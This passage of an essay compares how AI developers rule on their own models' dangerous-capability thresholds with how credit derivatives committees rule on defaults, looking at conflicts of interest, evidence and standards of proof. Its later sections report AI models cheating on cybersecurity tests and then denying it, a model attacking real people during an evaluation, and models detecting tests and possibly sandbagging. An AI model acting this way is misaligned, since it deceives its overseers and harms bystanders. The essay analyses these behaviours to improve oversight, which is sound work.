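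| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Treated as High, OpenAI's first | OpenAI | Cyber safeguards at release |
| 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating AI research | Not crossed | Anthropic | Published a report on sabotage risk anyway |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High, in three areas | Treated as High in biology and cybersecurity, not in AI self-improvement | OpenAI | Safeguards for each model |
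| 7 August 2026 | Astra, unreleased | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule out | OpenAI | Paused non-compliant work and monitored the rest |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Crossed | OpenAI | Release with stronger safeguards two days later |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, biology; High, AI self-improvement | Neither crossed | OpenAI | Kept the safeguards for High in biology |
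| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, with uncertainty | Anthropic, quoted by Zinner | System card published with the ruling |
| 10 November 2026 | None; Anthropic's research as a whole | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Met | Anthropic, quoted by Zinner | Disclosure in a securities filing |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical, cybersecurity; High, biology | Both models crossed both | OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz | Release with stronger safeguards |
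| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High, AI self-improvement | Astra crossed, Sol did not | OpenAI, quoted by Mowshowitz | More monitoring and alignment checks |

The companies have been willing to rule against their own interests. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, credited it for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level in AI self-improvement instead of dodging the question. But he did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when it mattered most.

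Companies announced most of their positive rulings with a release, or just before one, when they already had safeguards they considered adequate. The main exceptions are OpenAI's ruling of 7 August and Anthropic's of 10 November. The timing has an innocent explanation, since a release is the natural time to publish a system card. But it also means that outsiders rarely see what happens when a company finds that its model has crossed a threshold and its safeguards are not ready.

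Some rulings may never become public. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it was deploying externally at the High level for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

### Compared with the credit committees

The most important difference is probably that nobody outside an AI company can force it to rule on whether a threshold was crossed. A trader who thinks a borrower has defaulted can put the question to the committee if just one voting member accepts a signed request. A biologist who thinks a released model has become dangerous can write to the developer, publish the evidence or complain to a politician, but the company does not have to issue a ruling.

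Employees have slightly more options. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that gave staff more ways to report possible breaches of its safety framework and let them make informal inquiries first. Employees may know about a problem long before anyone else does, but they also have careers at the company, and often shares in it, to worry about. An anonymous trader asking about someone else's debts doesn't have those concerns.

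There is also no public record of how anyone voted. When the credit committee split nine to six over CEMEX, outsiders could see that the case was close and how each firm voted. OpenAI's account of Astra attributes the final determination to "leadership". If the Safety Advisory Group had been split on whether the safeguards were sufficient, or leadership had overruled it, the release would probably have looked the same to outsiders. Publishing the group's recommendation and the number of members who disagreed would be quite informative and reveal little to attackers.

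An AI company writes the definition of a threshold, chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and then grades its own model, whereas a credit committee cannot change its definitions during a case. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used one existing test and introduced three new ones with unpublished laboratory data. It set provisional pass marks for the new tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests. On the one that involved predicting which bat coronaviruses could enter which animals' cells, its best score was 0.45 against a pass mark of 0.75. Although OpenAI consulted outsiders and the scores were not especially close, it would have been better for someone else to set the pass marks, particularly since OpenAI acknowledged that choosing them was difficult.

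Companies also judge whether they have followed their own procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some tests without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably true, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But it also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. An outside judge might have agreed to the extension, but would at least have asked whether a three-day delay justified it.

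Unlike a credit committee, which works to a timetable, an AI company can usually decide for itself when to rule. OpenAI sets strict deadlines in other parts of its safety work. It says that if its monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a model's behaviour, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. There seems to be no comparable public rule for threshold rulings, but a company could fairly easily write one, such as a deadline after which it must treat an unresolved question as a "yes".

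### The companies' case for deciding themselves

There are good reasons to leave the decision with the developer, and the Astra case illustrates most of them.

One argument for letting companies rule on their own thresholds is expertise. The people who built a model know how to get the best performance from it, and they can build tests that outsiders could not. To assess AI self-improvement, for example, OpenAI tested whether Astra could find 41 real bugs from the company's internal research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Astra scored about 78%, below the company's provisional threshold for High. An outside panel would not have had the bugs, and might have had trouble judging how hard they were.

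Developers also have better access to their models than outsiders do. OpenAI's experts could run a model for days with large amounts of computing power, and test versions trained not to refuse dangerous requests. This can make a company's ruling stricter than an outsider's. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, found it much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one suite of 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A panel with only those results might well have ruled that Astra was below Critical. OpenAI, which also had results from its own tests, ruled that Astra had reached Critical.

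Speed matters because a model can be dangerous while people are still discussing it. OpenAI gathered its first worrying results on Astra over a few days, reached a conclusion on the night of 6 August and acted on it the next day. An outside committee would have needed time to get access and read the evidence, possibly more than the three weeks OpenAI itself took to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm ruling.

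AI companies also have reasons to keep their evidence secret. A convincing demonstration that a model can break into well-protected software also shows how to do it. During one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers. A credit committee circulates public documents among 15 competing firms, but circulating this kind of evidence so widely would be reckless. The companies also have commercial secrets to protect, though that is a less appealing reason to withhold evidence from the public.

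These arguments seem to better support letting the developer run the tests and take the first precautions than letting it make the final ruling. OpenAI can share access when it wants to, as it did when it gave SecureBio a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. Outsiders can also handle dangerous secrets. Irregular itself found previously unknown flaws and is reporting them to the people who can fix them. To act quickly, a company could apply safeguards as soon as it becomes worried and let someone else decide later whether it may remove them.

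Expertise is harder to replace, because many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that build them. The credit market had a similar problem, so it gave votes to the banks that traded the contracts.

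## Conflicts of interest among those who vote

### Who holds the seats

The 15 voting members of a full determinations committee are ten dealers and five investment firms. Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), the eight eligible dealers that trade the most credit derivatives worldwide sit on all five regional committees, and each committee adds the next two largest in its own region. Investment firms must meet a size requirement, such as managing at least $1 billion, and the secretary chooses largely by lot among those that qualify. At least one must run private funds, such as hedge funds, and at least one must run registered funds, such as mutual funds. Clearing houses take part in the discussions but have no vote.

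Committee seats have become harder to fill. Five non-dealers voted on a rule change in October 2020, according to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2020). By April 2024, the committees had three non-dealers and nine dealers (eight in Australia and New Zealand). The committees that took office on 29 April 2026 have one fewer dealer, according to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026). The three remaining non-dealers are Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO.

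In its 2024 review for ISDA, Linklaters heard several reasons for the decline. Members must supply staff at short notice and run procedures to control conflicts of interest, which is hard for investment firms with small legal departments. Some also fear being drawn into a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit, even one they would win. Dealers bear significant costs too, but none of the members interviewed called this a major obstacle.

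### The charge against the voters

Choosing committee members by trading volume makes it very likely that some will have money at stake. In *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets* (2015), which Linklaters quoted at length, the legal scholar Dan Awrey called this an "obvious and potentially fatal structural flaw". Awrey warned that dealers might "vote their book", meaning vote for whichever answer made them money. Members might also trade favours, supporting another member's preferred answer now in return for support later.

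Suppose a bank has bought $100 million more protection on a company than it has sold, and traders expect an auction price of 30%. A ruling that a credit event occurred is worth $70 million to the bank. Another bank might trade ten times as much but have bought and sold equal amounts, so it gains nothing from either ruling. Trading volume is therefore a poor guide to how conflicted a member is. Linklaters thought investment firms were more likely than dealers to have a position in one direction, so giving them more seats would not solve the problem.

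Banks may also have a business relationship with the borrower. A lawyer quoted in GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, an early article on the committees, wanted guidelines to cover client relationships as well as trading positions. A bank that hopes to arrange a company's next bond issue has a reason not to declare the company in default, even if the bank holds no swaps on it.

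### The defences

The committees' designers expected conflicts of interest and chose to manage them. According to the Risk.net article *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults*, they assumed that a traded market needed judges who understood the product and cared about its future. Every swap has a buyer and a seller, so a committee of large traders should include firms on both sides, especially since members have to vote.

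This is reasonable, but purchases and sales only have to balance across the whole market, not across 15 firms. Suppose each member is equally likely to gain from a "yes" or from a "no", independently of the others. The chance that at least 12 of 15 members would gain from the same answer is about 3.5%, and the chance that at least nine of 11 would is about 6.5%. The true risk could be higher, because real positions are not independent. Dealers have similar clients and may end up on the same side, though many will have little at stake in any given case.

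An ISDA spokesman early on defended the committees to GlobalCapital by saying that votes were public and that a ruling needed a supermajority. Publishing the votes presumably discourages obviously absurd ones. But outsiders can't see the firms' positions, so they usually cannot tell whether a firm voted for its own profit.

A better defence is that members may regret a precedent that suits them today when they are on the other side of a future case. The people who attend are now always lawyers, and Linklaters heard that their professional duties and their distance from the trading desks encourage them to consider future cases.

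No published study seems to compare members' votes with their trading positions. Outsiders lack the data, although regulators with access to trading records could probably do such a study. The committees' votes are usually unanimous, but this is only weak evidence of honesty. Firms with opposing positions presumably voted the same way in many cases, but most cases were obvious and left little room for a self-interested vote. Close cases, such as the nine-to-six vote on CEMEX, would be much more informative.

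Suspicion of biased voting can do harm even if it is wrong. One person told Linklaters that the belief in biased voting was "relatively widely held", including among people who used to trade distressed debt at the banks. This person thought the belief was probably mistaken but still put some investors off the market. Most of the regulators interviewed named conflicts of interest as their main concern about the committees.

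Members may also have a bias unrelated to their positions. Several people told Linklaters that fear of lawsuits and investigations had made members somewhat conservative about drawing conclusions from the evidence. Linklaters had no reason to believe that this had changed any result.

### What the 80% rule prevents

A ruling needs 80% of the committee's 15 votes, which is 12. A self-interested group therefore needs 12 members to impose its answer, but only four to block everyone else's, because the other 11 votes are just 73%. A blocked question goes to outside reviewers, so the group may still not get the answer it wants. The rule gives strong protection against a minority that wants a false ruling, but less against one that wants a delay.

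The rule also prevents the dealers from deciding alone. On a full committee, the ten dealers need two of the five non-dealers to vote with them. Most of the 2026 committees have 11 votes and need nine for a ruling, so the eight dealers need one of the three non-dealers, which are investment firms. Those firms can still block a ruling the dealers want, but now only if all three vote against it.

### The 2016 conduct rules

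ISDA's spokesman had also told GlobalCapital that it had no explicit language on conflicts of interest. The committees voted to add some in January 2016. ISDA (2016) announced that every member firm would need written policies for managing conflicts, choosing its representatives, handling confidential information and deciding how to vote.

The most important restriction is on who may decide a firm's vote. ISDA's rules exclude anyone who carries out, or has authority over, activities such as trading and sales in business lines that a ruling could affect. A firm can make an exception for people whose work it considers independent enough, if it records its reasons. Those who decide the vote must base it on a "commercially reasonable analysis" of the permitted information. A firm that uses only legal, compliance or similar staff, and holds them to this standard, automatically meets the requirement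 to manage conflicts.

These rules leave large gaps, as Linklaters found:

- The people who decide the vote may know how much their firm stands to gain or lose.
- Traders may talk to them about the case, and the rules do not stop a trader from arguing for a particular answer.
- A member cannot withdraw because of its trading position.
- The secretary does not check whether firms follow their policies, and has no process for dealing with a breach.

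Some firms go further than the rules require. Several told Linklaters that their representatives might know about particular trades but must not know the firm's overall position. But other traders cannot see these policies, and a firm can weaken them at any time. One regulator pointed out that banks also had conflict policies when they submitted figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and that those policies had not prevented manipulation.

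The ban on withdrawing is harder to judge than the other gaps. It ensures that firms from both sides vote, which is part of the original defence, and it stops members from avoiding awkward cases. But it also forces a firm to vote when it knows it cannot control its conflict of interest. Linklaters recommended allowing withdrawal in such cases, which seems right, since a firm that admits it cannot judge fairly adds little to the balance between the two sides.

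### Could three independent members block a ruling?

Linklaters proposed a stricter code of conduct, under which the people deciding a firm's vote could not know its net position or discuss the merits of a case with its traders. It also wanted to let a simple majority of a committee send a question to a panel of independent lawyers. The regulators it interviewed preferred to send all questions about credit events to such a panel, but Linklaters wanted to try the panel in a smaller role first.

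Linklaters' third main proposal was to add up to three independent voting members, such as retired judges, one of whom would chair the meetings. Some feared that the independents would be "bamboozled", and others feared that the rest of the committee would defer to them too much. Linklaters dismissed both worries, at least for retired judges, who are used to absorbing complicated material and listening to opposing views.

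Three independents voting together could not have blocked a supermajority on most of the committees as they stood in 2024, although Linklaters called three the ideal number because it said they could. Those committees had 12 trading firms. If all 12 agreed, they would have had 12 of the 15 votes, which is exactly 80%, and the rules require only "at least 80%". The result is the same if the committees are resized to eight dealers and four non-dealers, as Linklaters also proposed.

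If a committee has *t* trading firms and three independents, the trading firms hold *t* ÷ (*t* + 3) of the vote. This share is below 80% only when *t* is 11 or fewer.

| Committee | Total votes | Needed to rule | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full committee | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Most regions, 2024 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Most regions, 2026 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Most regions in 2024, plus three independents | 15 | 12 | 4 |
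| Linklaters' proposed size, plus three independents | 15 | 12 | 4 |
| Most regions in 2026, plus three independents | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Full committee, plus three independents | 18 | 15 | 4 |

The claim that independents hold a veto would be true of the 2026 committees, but only because another dealer has left. They would lose the veto if one new firm joined. The easiest fix would be to require more than 80% of the votes, or at least one independent vote, for any ruling. Independents could still be useful without a veto, since they could ask awkward questions and would need only one trading firm to join them to block a ruling.

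### What the market accepted

In 2024, ISDA had Boston Consulting Group consult the market on the proposals. The consultation drew 50 respondents, according to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review of the functioning of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). ISDA reported broad support for appointing up to three independent members. More respondents favoured this than favoured stricter procedures or an independent panel, according to *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults*. Mayer Brown listed among the proposals needing more work the one for independent auditors, who would have checked members' compliance.

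Lawyers also disagreed about the panel. In IFR's *Lawyers welcome CDS panel proposals*, Julia Lu of the law firm Ashurst worried that the panel could start a shift away from a system that had worked well enough. Simon Firth, who led the Linklaters review, replied that the idea had come from a couple of committee members who wanted to be able to refer difficult decisions.

In October 2025, the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee went further, voting to seek a new administrator on the premise that the process would generally stop relying on decisions by market participants. The following month, ISDA (2025) described adding independent members as an "agreed" structural change. In June 2026, it also described moving towards a decision-making body without market participants as agreed.

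But the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026) said that the appointment did not mean major structural changes had been approved. Any such change would still need a 30-day public consultation and a supermajority vote of the Governance Committee. Judging by the membership list in the Governance Committee's resolutions (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2026), eight of the 11 firms that vote on most determinations committees also had seats on it in July 2026, so these eight would help decide whether they are replaced.

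By late October 2026, more than two years after the Linklaters review, trading firms still cast every vote, and there was no sign of independent members or tighter conduct rules. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee had discussed letting determinations committees vote to send a case straight to external review, but in February it left the idea for further development. Its *Agenda* (2026) for April covered other matters, such as published reasons and confidential information.

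The Governance Committee handled one of its own conflicts more strictly. S&P Global was already a member when it won the administrator's job. When the bids came up at the February meeting, ISDA withheld the details because infrastructure firms were present. The determinations committees have no comparable way to keep a firm out of a case in which it has a large position.

### Who would oppose an AI developer?

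The credit market can tolerate judges who have a stake in the outcome partly because their interests may cancel out. Interests would be much less likely to cancel out on a panel of AI companies, because the public, which gains most from caution, would have no seat.

An insurer might be the closest thing to a natural opponent. If it covered harm caused by a model, it would lose money when a dangerous model escaped safeguards, so it would have reason to argue for caution. But the catastrophes the thresholds are meant to prevent could cost more than any insurer would agree to cover, and an insurer would have little reason to worry about losses above its limit.

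Rival developers are a more obvious choice, since they have the expertise and would benefit from a competitor's delay. A company that has already paid for stronger safeguards would also want others to bear the same cost. But a company a few months behind the leader expects to reach the same threshold soon, and any strict reading it argues for now would then apply to its own model. Its interest in delaying a competitor conflicts with its interest in a lenient precedent, and it is hard to predict which would be stronger.

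Awrey's worry about trading favours is more serious for votes on AI thresholds than for votes on credit events. If two banks trade votes on credit events, some other trader loses money and has a reason to complain. If two AI companies each vote that the other's model has not crossed a threshold, both gain, and the public bears the risk. The companies might not even need to discuss the arrangement, and competition law might limit what they could discuss.

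A panel that included developers would therefore need enough outsiders to stop them from clearing each other's models. Suppose eight developers have votes and it takes 80% to rule that a model is below a threshold. Voting together, the developers could pass that ruling against two outsiders, with exactly 80% of the vote, but not against three, with only 73%. If the developer of the model under review could not vote, two outsiders would be enough to block the other seven. Blocking the ruling would only help if the safeguards stayed in place after a failed vote.

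Publishing the votes might work better for AI thresholds than it does for credit events. Outsiders cannot see a bank's position, but they would know roughly what each AI company stood to gain and could notice if one always voted leniently.

### Conduct rules inside an AI company

The 2016 rules are weak, but AI companies' own procedures would not meet one important requirement, which bars a bank from letting someone with authority over trading decide its vote. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who run the business have had a say in the final ruling.

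A company could give the ruling to someone with no authority over products or revenue, and let its leaders make the safeguards stricter but not overrule a finding that a threshold was crossed. This would cost little and would probably help a bit. But an AI company can't hide its interests from the person who rules, as a bank can hide its position from the person who votes. Whether a bank gains from a credit event changes from case to case, so its lawyer may not know. Everyone at an AI company knows which ruling would be more convenient, and many of them own shares in the company.

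### Evaluators' fees and access

Outside evaluators are better placed to be neutral, since they don't sell the model or compete with it. But they may depend on the developer for money, and nearly always do for access to the model. The credit market has a big advantage here, because a troubled borrower does not choose the committee's members or pay them to rule, and cannot stop them from reading public documents.

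An evaluator paid by a developer may hesitate to upset it. Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the borrowers they rate usually pay them. Refusing the developer's money removes this pressure, but the evaluator still depends on developers for access to their models. Without the newest models to test, it would soon have little to offer, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them. Its staff may also hope to work for those companies.

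In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI controlled when SecureBio received the model and which versions it could test. SecureBio reported a real weakness, so this control is not evidence that it went easy on OpenAI. But a less cooperative developer could have offered less access or chosen a different evaluator, and the public might never have known.

Some of Linklaters' ideas would help. Members of its proposed panel would serve for a set period and be paid from the committees' general budget. Similarly, AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign evaluators to models for fixed terms. The companies would have to promise access in advance, so that they could not drop an evaluator after an unwelcome finding. Agreeing on the payments might be difficult. Mayer Brown noted that even the credit market's proposed levy on transactions needed more work.

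Finding suitable members would probably be harder still. Linklaters thought there would be plenty of suitable lawyers for the credit committees, because the work is mostly legal. An AI panel would need people who can tell whether a test has shown everything a model can do, and many of them work for the developers or recently did. The panel would have to decide how long ago a member must have left a developer, and whether former employees must first sell their shares. If its rules were too strict, it might have nobody left who understood the tests.

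## What evidence a ruling may rest on

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still rule wrongly if its evidence is poor. A credit determinations committee may rely only on information that is already public or that it can publish on its website. A member bank might know from its own lending that a company has missed a payment, but the committee cannot use that information unless it can publish it.

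### Credit events that nobody can prove

The rule resembles the one for private notices, in which a buyer has to cite public information. It lets everyone see the basis for a ruling that binds them, and it probably stops members from swaying a vote with claims that nobody else can test. The drawback, as Linklaters acknowledged in its 2024 review for ISDA, is that a credit event may happen without enough usable evidence to prove it. The buyer then gets nothing. Linklaters fairly attributed this to the drafting of the contract rather than to the committees.

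Private loans are the main example. The market may know that a loan exists without knowing its terms, so the committee may be unable to tell whether a default on it counts or whether to include it in the auction. But a buyer settling by the older method could often hand over the same loan, because many loan agreements let the holder show the documents to a possible purchaser. If the company's bonds trade at 40% of face value and the private loan at 30%, leaving the loan out of the auction means that a buyer with $10 million of protection receives about $6 million instead of $7 million.

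A law firm could read the loan documents in confidence and confirm that the loan qualifies. Linklaters doubted this would work well, because everyone would depend on one firm's judgment about a point that lawyers could dispute and that might decide the case. Nobody could challenge the finding, and the firm could not fully explain it without revealing the terms. Linklaters suggested that standard loan documents could instead require the borrower to certify that the loan qualifies, since the committee could publish the certificate. It left the choice to a wider review of the product.

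### Who has to find the evidence

The committees have no duty to investigate or to check the information they receive, but they often look for more, sometimes by asking the borrower, which adds to the delays. Some investment firms told Linklaters that the committees should be responsible for gathering evidence, because the dealers on them have the contacts and resources. Linklaters thought the traders who want a ruling should remain responsible for providing it. Dealers could still make enquiries through their business units, as they mostly do now, but openly as market participants.

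Its proposed checklist would make this burden clearer by stating, for each type of credit event, what information would be enough to establish each point. Some points would need no evidence, such as whether a grace period had run out. An asker could also rely on inference, for example by arguing that a bank must be insolvent because the authorities have stepped in. If something was missing, the question would have no effect until someone supplied it. Knowing early that something is missing matters a lot to a buyer who has only 60 days to submit a complete request.

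Traders also sometimes send the committees written arguments. Some members read them, while others refuse because they might contain private information. The rest of the market may never see them. Linklaters thought it unfair to decide after hearing only one side, and proposed publishing short submissions from lawyers so that others could reply. Some of the people it consulted worried that the website would fill with weak arguments, including some meant to move prices.

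In the credit market, somebody can usually make money by finding a missing document. An AI panel with no duty to investigate would mostly hear from the developer, so it would need its own investigators or would have to pay someone to argue the other side.

### More likely than not

The committees' rules require members to act "in a commercially reasonable manner" but give little guidance on how sure they must be. Linklaters recommended the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in civil cases, under which a committee should accept a claim if it is more likely than not to be true. Members could still disagree about how far to trust a source or what to infer from it. Linklaters hoped a clear standard would make members less timid, because some people seemed to think a finding was a mistake if later evidence disproved it.

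Under its proposed "not proven" verdict, the committee would name the points on which it lacked reliable evidence, so that traders knew what to look for. The same practice would be useful for AI, because the next tester would learn much more from "We found no sign of the ability, but nobody tested the model with specialist software" than from "threshold not crossed".

A standard of 50% suits credit events because the two possible errors are about equally bad.

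### The developer's evidence

A strict public-information rule would make it almost impossible to rule that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold, because the developer has the model and the test results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, acknowledges that the public cannot see what is happening inside AI companies. It proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams.

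For now, much outside testing depends on the developer's goodwill. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest AI equivalent of the law firm's confidential reading of loan documents. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings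 depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

This is much better than a bare assurance, but Linklaters' objection still applies. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. To address this, two or three organisations could assess the same secret evidence separately and publish how far they agreed. Outsiders still couldn't check the evidence, but they would learn whether the conclusion depended on who had assessed it.

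Even full access does not make test results conclusive, because they depend on how hard the testers try. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers its evaluations since November 2023. It found that scaffolding (the software and tools that testers build around a model) remains a key factor in what the best systems can do, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers built poor scaffolding.

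A high score can mislead too. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that all five did. Most did not admit it when asked. A panel would need to see what the model did during the test as well as its score.

### "We cannot rule it out"

When evidence about whether a model crossed a threshold was weak, AI companies have ruled that "we cannot rule it out", as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI at first did for Astra. Applying safeguards on this basis reverses the credit market's burden of proof, which requires the person alleging a credit event to supply the evidence.

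The reversal makes sense because a company that adds safeguards while in doubt can remove them later, but it cannot undo an attack. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

No test can completely rule out a hidden ability. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would cover every model, so the company must be willing to ignore some doubt, and it usually doesn't state how much. In June 2026, Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the chance of a crossing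 was 5% or 40%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made a similar complaint about the next such ruling. In one exercise, people used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold but asked what score would have put it above, which seems reasonable.

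Anthropic may be moving away from such clear lines. According to *Section 2*, part of a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on deciding whether a threshold has been crossed and more on overall risk. This approach may describe the uncertainty better, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say that a commitment has been triggered.

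### Asking the staff

To judge whether a model has crossed its threshold for AI research, Anthropic has relied partly on asking its own employees. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace an entire set of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated test suite. The suite could therefore no longer measure how far the model was from the threshold, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, another part of the same summary.

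The other evidence included an internal survey of 18 people. Anthropic estimated that its researchers' productivity had risen about fourfold, but argued that this had not doubled the pace of progress, because extra work brings diminishing returns. It ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident in this ruling than in those for earlier models.

This argument depends on how quickly returns to research labour diminish. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to some power λ, where a lower λ means that returns diminish faster. Making researchers four times as productive then multiplies the pace by 4^λ. If λ is 0.3, perhaps because researchers are short of computing power for experiments, the pace is multiplied by about 1.5. If λ is 0.6, it is multiplied by about 2.3, which is over the threshold. The pace reaches the threshold, a doubling,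 when λ is exactly 0.5, and asking staff how productive they feel doesn't reveal whether the company's λ is above or below that value.

Staff see how the model performs in real work, which a test suite may miss. But with only 18 people, one changed answer moves the result by almost six percentage points. Staff may also misjudge their own productivity. Anthropic can publish the results, so a survey like this would satisfy the credit committees' rule on public information, but outsiders still couldn't check the experience behind the answers. It would help if someone outside the company wrote the questions and chose whom to ask.

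Anthropic also had a more objective measure, an index of AI capabilities over time. According to the summary of *Overview*, the index showed progress speeding up by between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on the date chosen as the turning point. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers, and only acceleration from automation counts toward the threshold. The ruling therefore depended on why progress had sped up, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge.

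By November 2026 the margin was very thin. Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's ruling that Mythos 5.2 was below this threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

### Models that suspect a test

A missed bond payment looks the same whether or not anyone is checking, but AI models increasingly notice when someone may be testing them, and may behave differently as a result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

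A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Anthropic tried to measure this for Mythos 5.2 by applying interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to transcripts from its behavioural audit. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little idea of how much behaviour had changed, or in which direction.

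A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being tested can greatly change how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

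These findings concern models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. In a test for a capability threshold, a model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The figures above don't show that Mythos 5.2 does this, but they make it harder to accept a poor result as evidence that the model lacks a capability.

Successes are easier to interpret. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the setting is not real. This applies even more strongly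 to capabilities, because a successful attack shows that the model can carry it out, whatever it believed about the target.

### How much doubt should be enough

"More likely than not" is too high a standard when one error is much worse than the other. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. If a panel orders safeguards and the model has not crossed it, the needless safeguards cost *c*. If the panel does nothing and the model has crossed it, the mistake costs *h*, after subtracting what the safeguards would have cost. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *c*, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *h*. The panel should therefore act when:

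*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If *c* is 1 and *h* is 19, the panel should act when the probability is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

| Cost of a missed crossing, compared with needless safeguards | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 3 times as much | 25% |
| 19 times as much | 5% |
| 99 times as much | 1% |

The credit committees belong in the top row, the balance of probabilities. METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how the choice of row can change a ruling. If the acceleration was as likely to be above 1.9 times as below it, it probably had not reached two, and a panel using the 50% standard would rule that the threshold was not crossed. But if three times was plausible, the chance that it had reached two was surely well above 5%, so a panel using the 5% standard would act. METR was estimating the effect of AI on the whole company's research, so its estimate would not settle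 whether Mythos 5.2 alone had crossed the threshold.

The 5% standard also demands a lot from the tests. Suppose a panel starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has crossed a threshold, and the model then fails the test. If the testers would have found a real capability 70% of the time, and a model below the threshold always fails, the remaining probability is:

(20% × 30%) ÷ (20% × 30% + 80%) ≈ 7%

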